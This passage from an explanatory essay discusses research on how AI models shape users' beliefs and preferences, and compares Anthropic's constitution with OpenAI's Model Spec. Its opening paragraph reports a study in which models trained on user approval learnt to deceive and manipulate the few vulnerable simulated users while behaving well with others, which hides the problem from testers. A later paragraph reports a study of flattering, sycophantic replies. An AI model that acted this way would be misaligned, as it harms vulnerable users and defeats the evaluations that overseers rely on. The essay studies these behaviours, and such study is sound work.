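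In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models learnt to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learnt to identify those users and behaved well with the rest. A company that tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem. The experiment shows what training on approval can teach a model, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how real people would change.

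In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

Becoming less willing to make up with a friend is a change of preference, but it may follow from a change of belief, such as becoming more certain that you are right. If a woman learnt that her friend had an innocent explanation and then wanted to apologise, she had valued the friendship all along. If she still didn't care to make up, the AI might have changed how much she valued the friendship. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

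The same question arises about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI systems influenced what people did, but the donations don't show that anyone became more generous. A man who has always wanted to help sick children may give because the AI convinced him that a particular charity does it well. If the charity does, the AI has helped him get what he already wanted.

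To find a fundamental change, researchers would have to correct any false beliefs afterwards and check whether the new preference remained, preferably months later. They would also need a comparison group that had not talked to an AI. People in the kidney study reversed up to a fifth of their answers to some questions with nobody persuading them, so without a comparison group, researchers could attribute changes to an AI that would have happened anyway.

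### The developers' rules

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values the company tries to train into its Claude models. It says that being helpful should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It also asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, and accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection.

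Endorsement on reflection is close to Bruckner's criterion, while "deep interests" suggests that some of a person's wants matter more than others, whatever she asks for. The constitution also tells Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. These aims can conflict, and Anthropic mostly relies on the model's judgement to balance them, because it thinks strict rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement has one advantage over the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues examined, because it can use facts that the scores leave out and so treat Diana and Bob differently. But the model acquired its judgement in training, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

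OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version says that an assistant may "politely push back" when a request goes against the user's best interests, while respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI has also said that its models should help people make their own best decisions, and discuss sensitive subjects without promoting an agenda. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Publishing the rules gives users some protection against the kind of influence Colburn objects to, which works only if they don't notice it.

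Under OpenAI's wording, Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier request about unhealthy food, then order the fast food if she insisted, so her later preference would prevail. Under Anthropic's wording, the assistant would have more room to follow the earlier request if it judged that her health was one of her deep interests. Alice could reply that she is an adult and has changed her mind, and the assistant would then have to decide whether to believe her.
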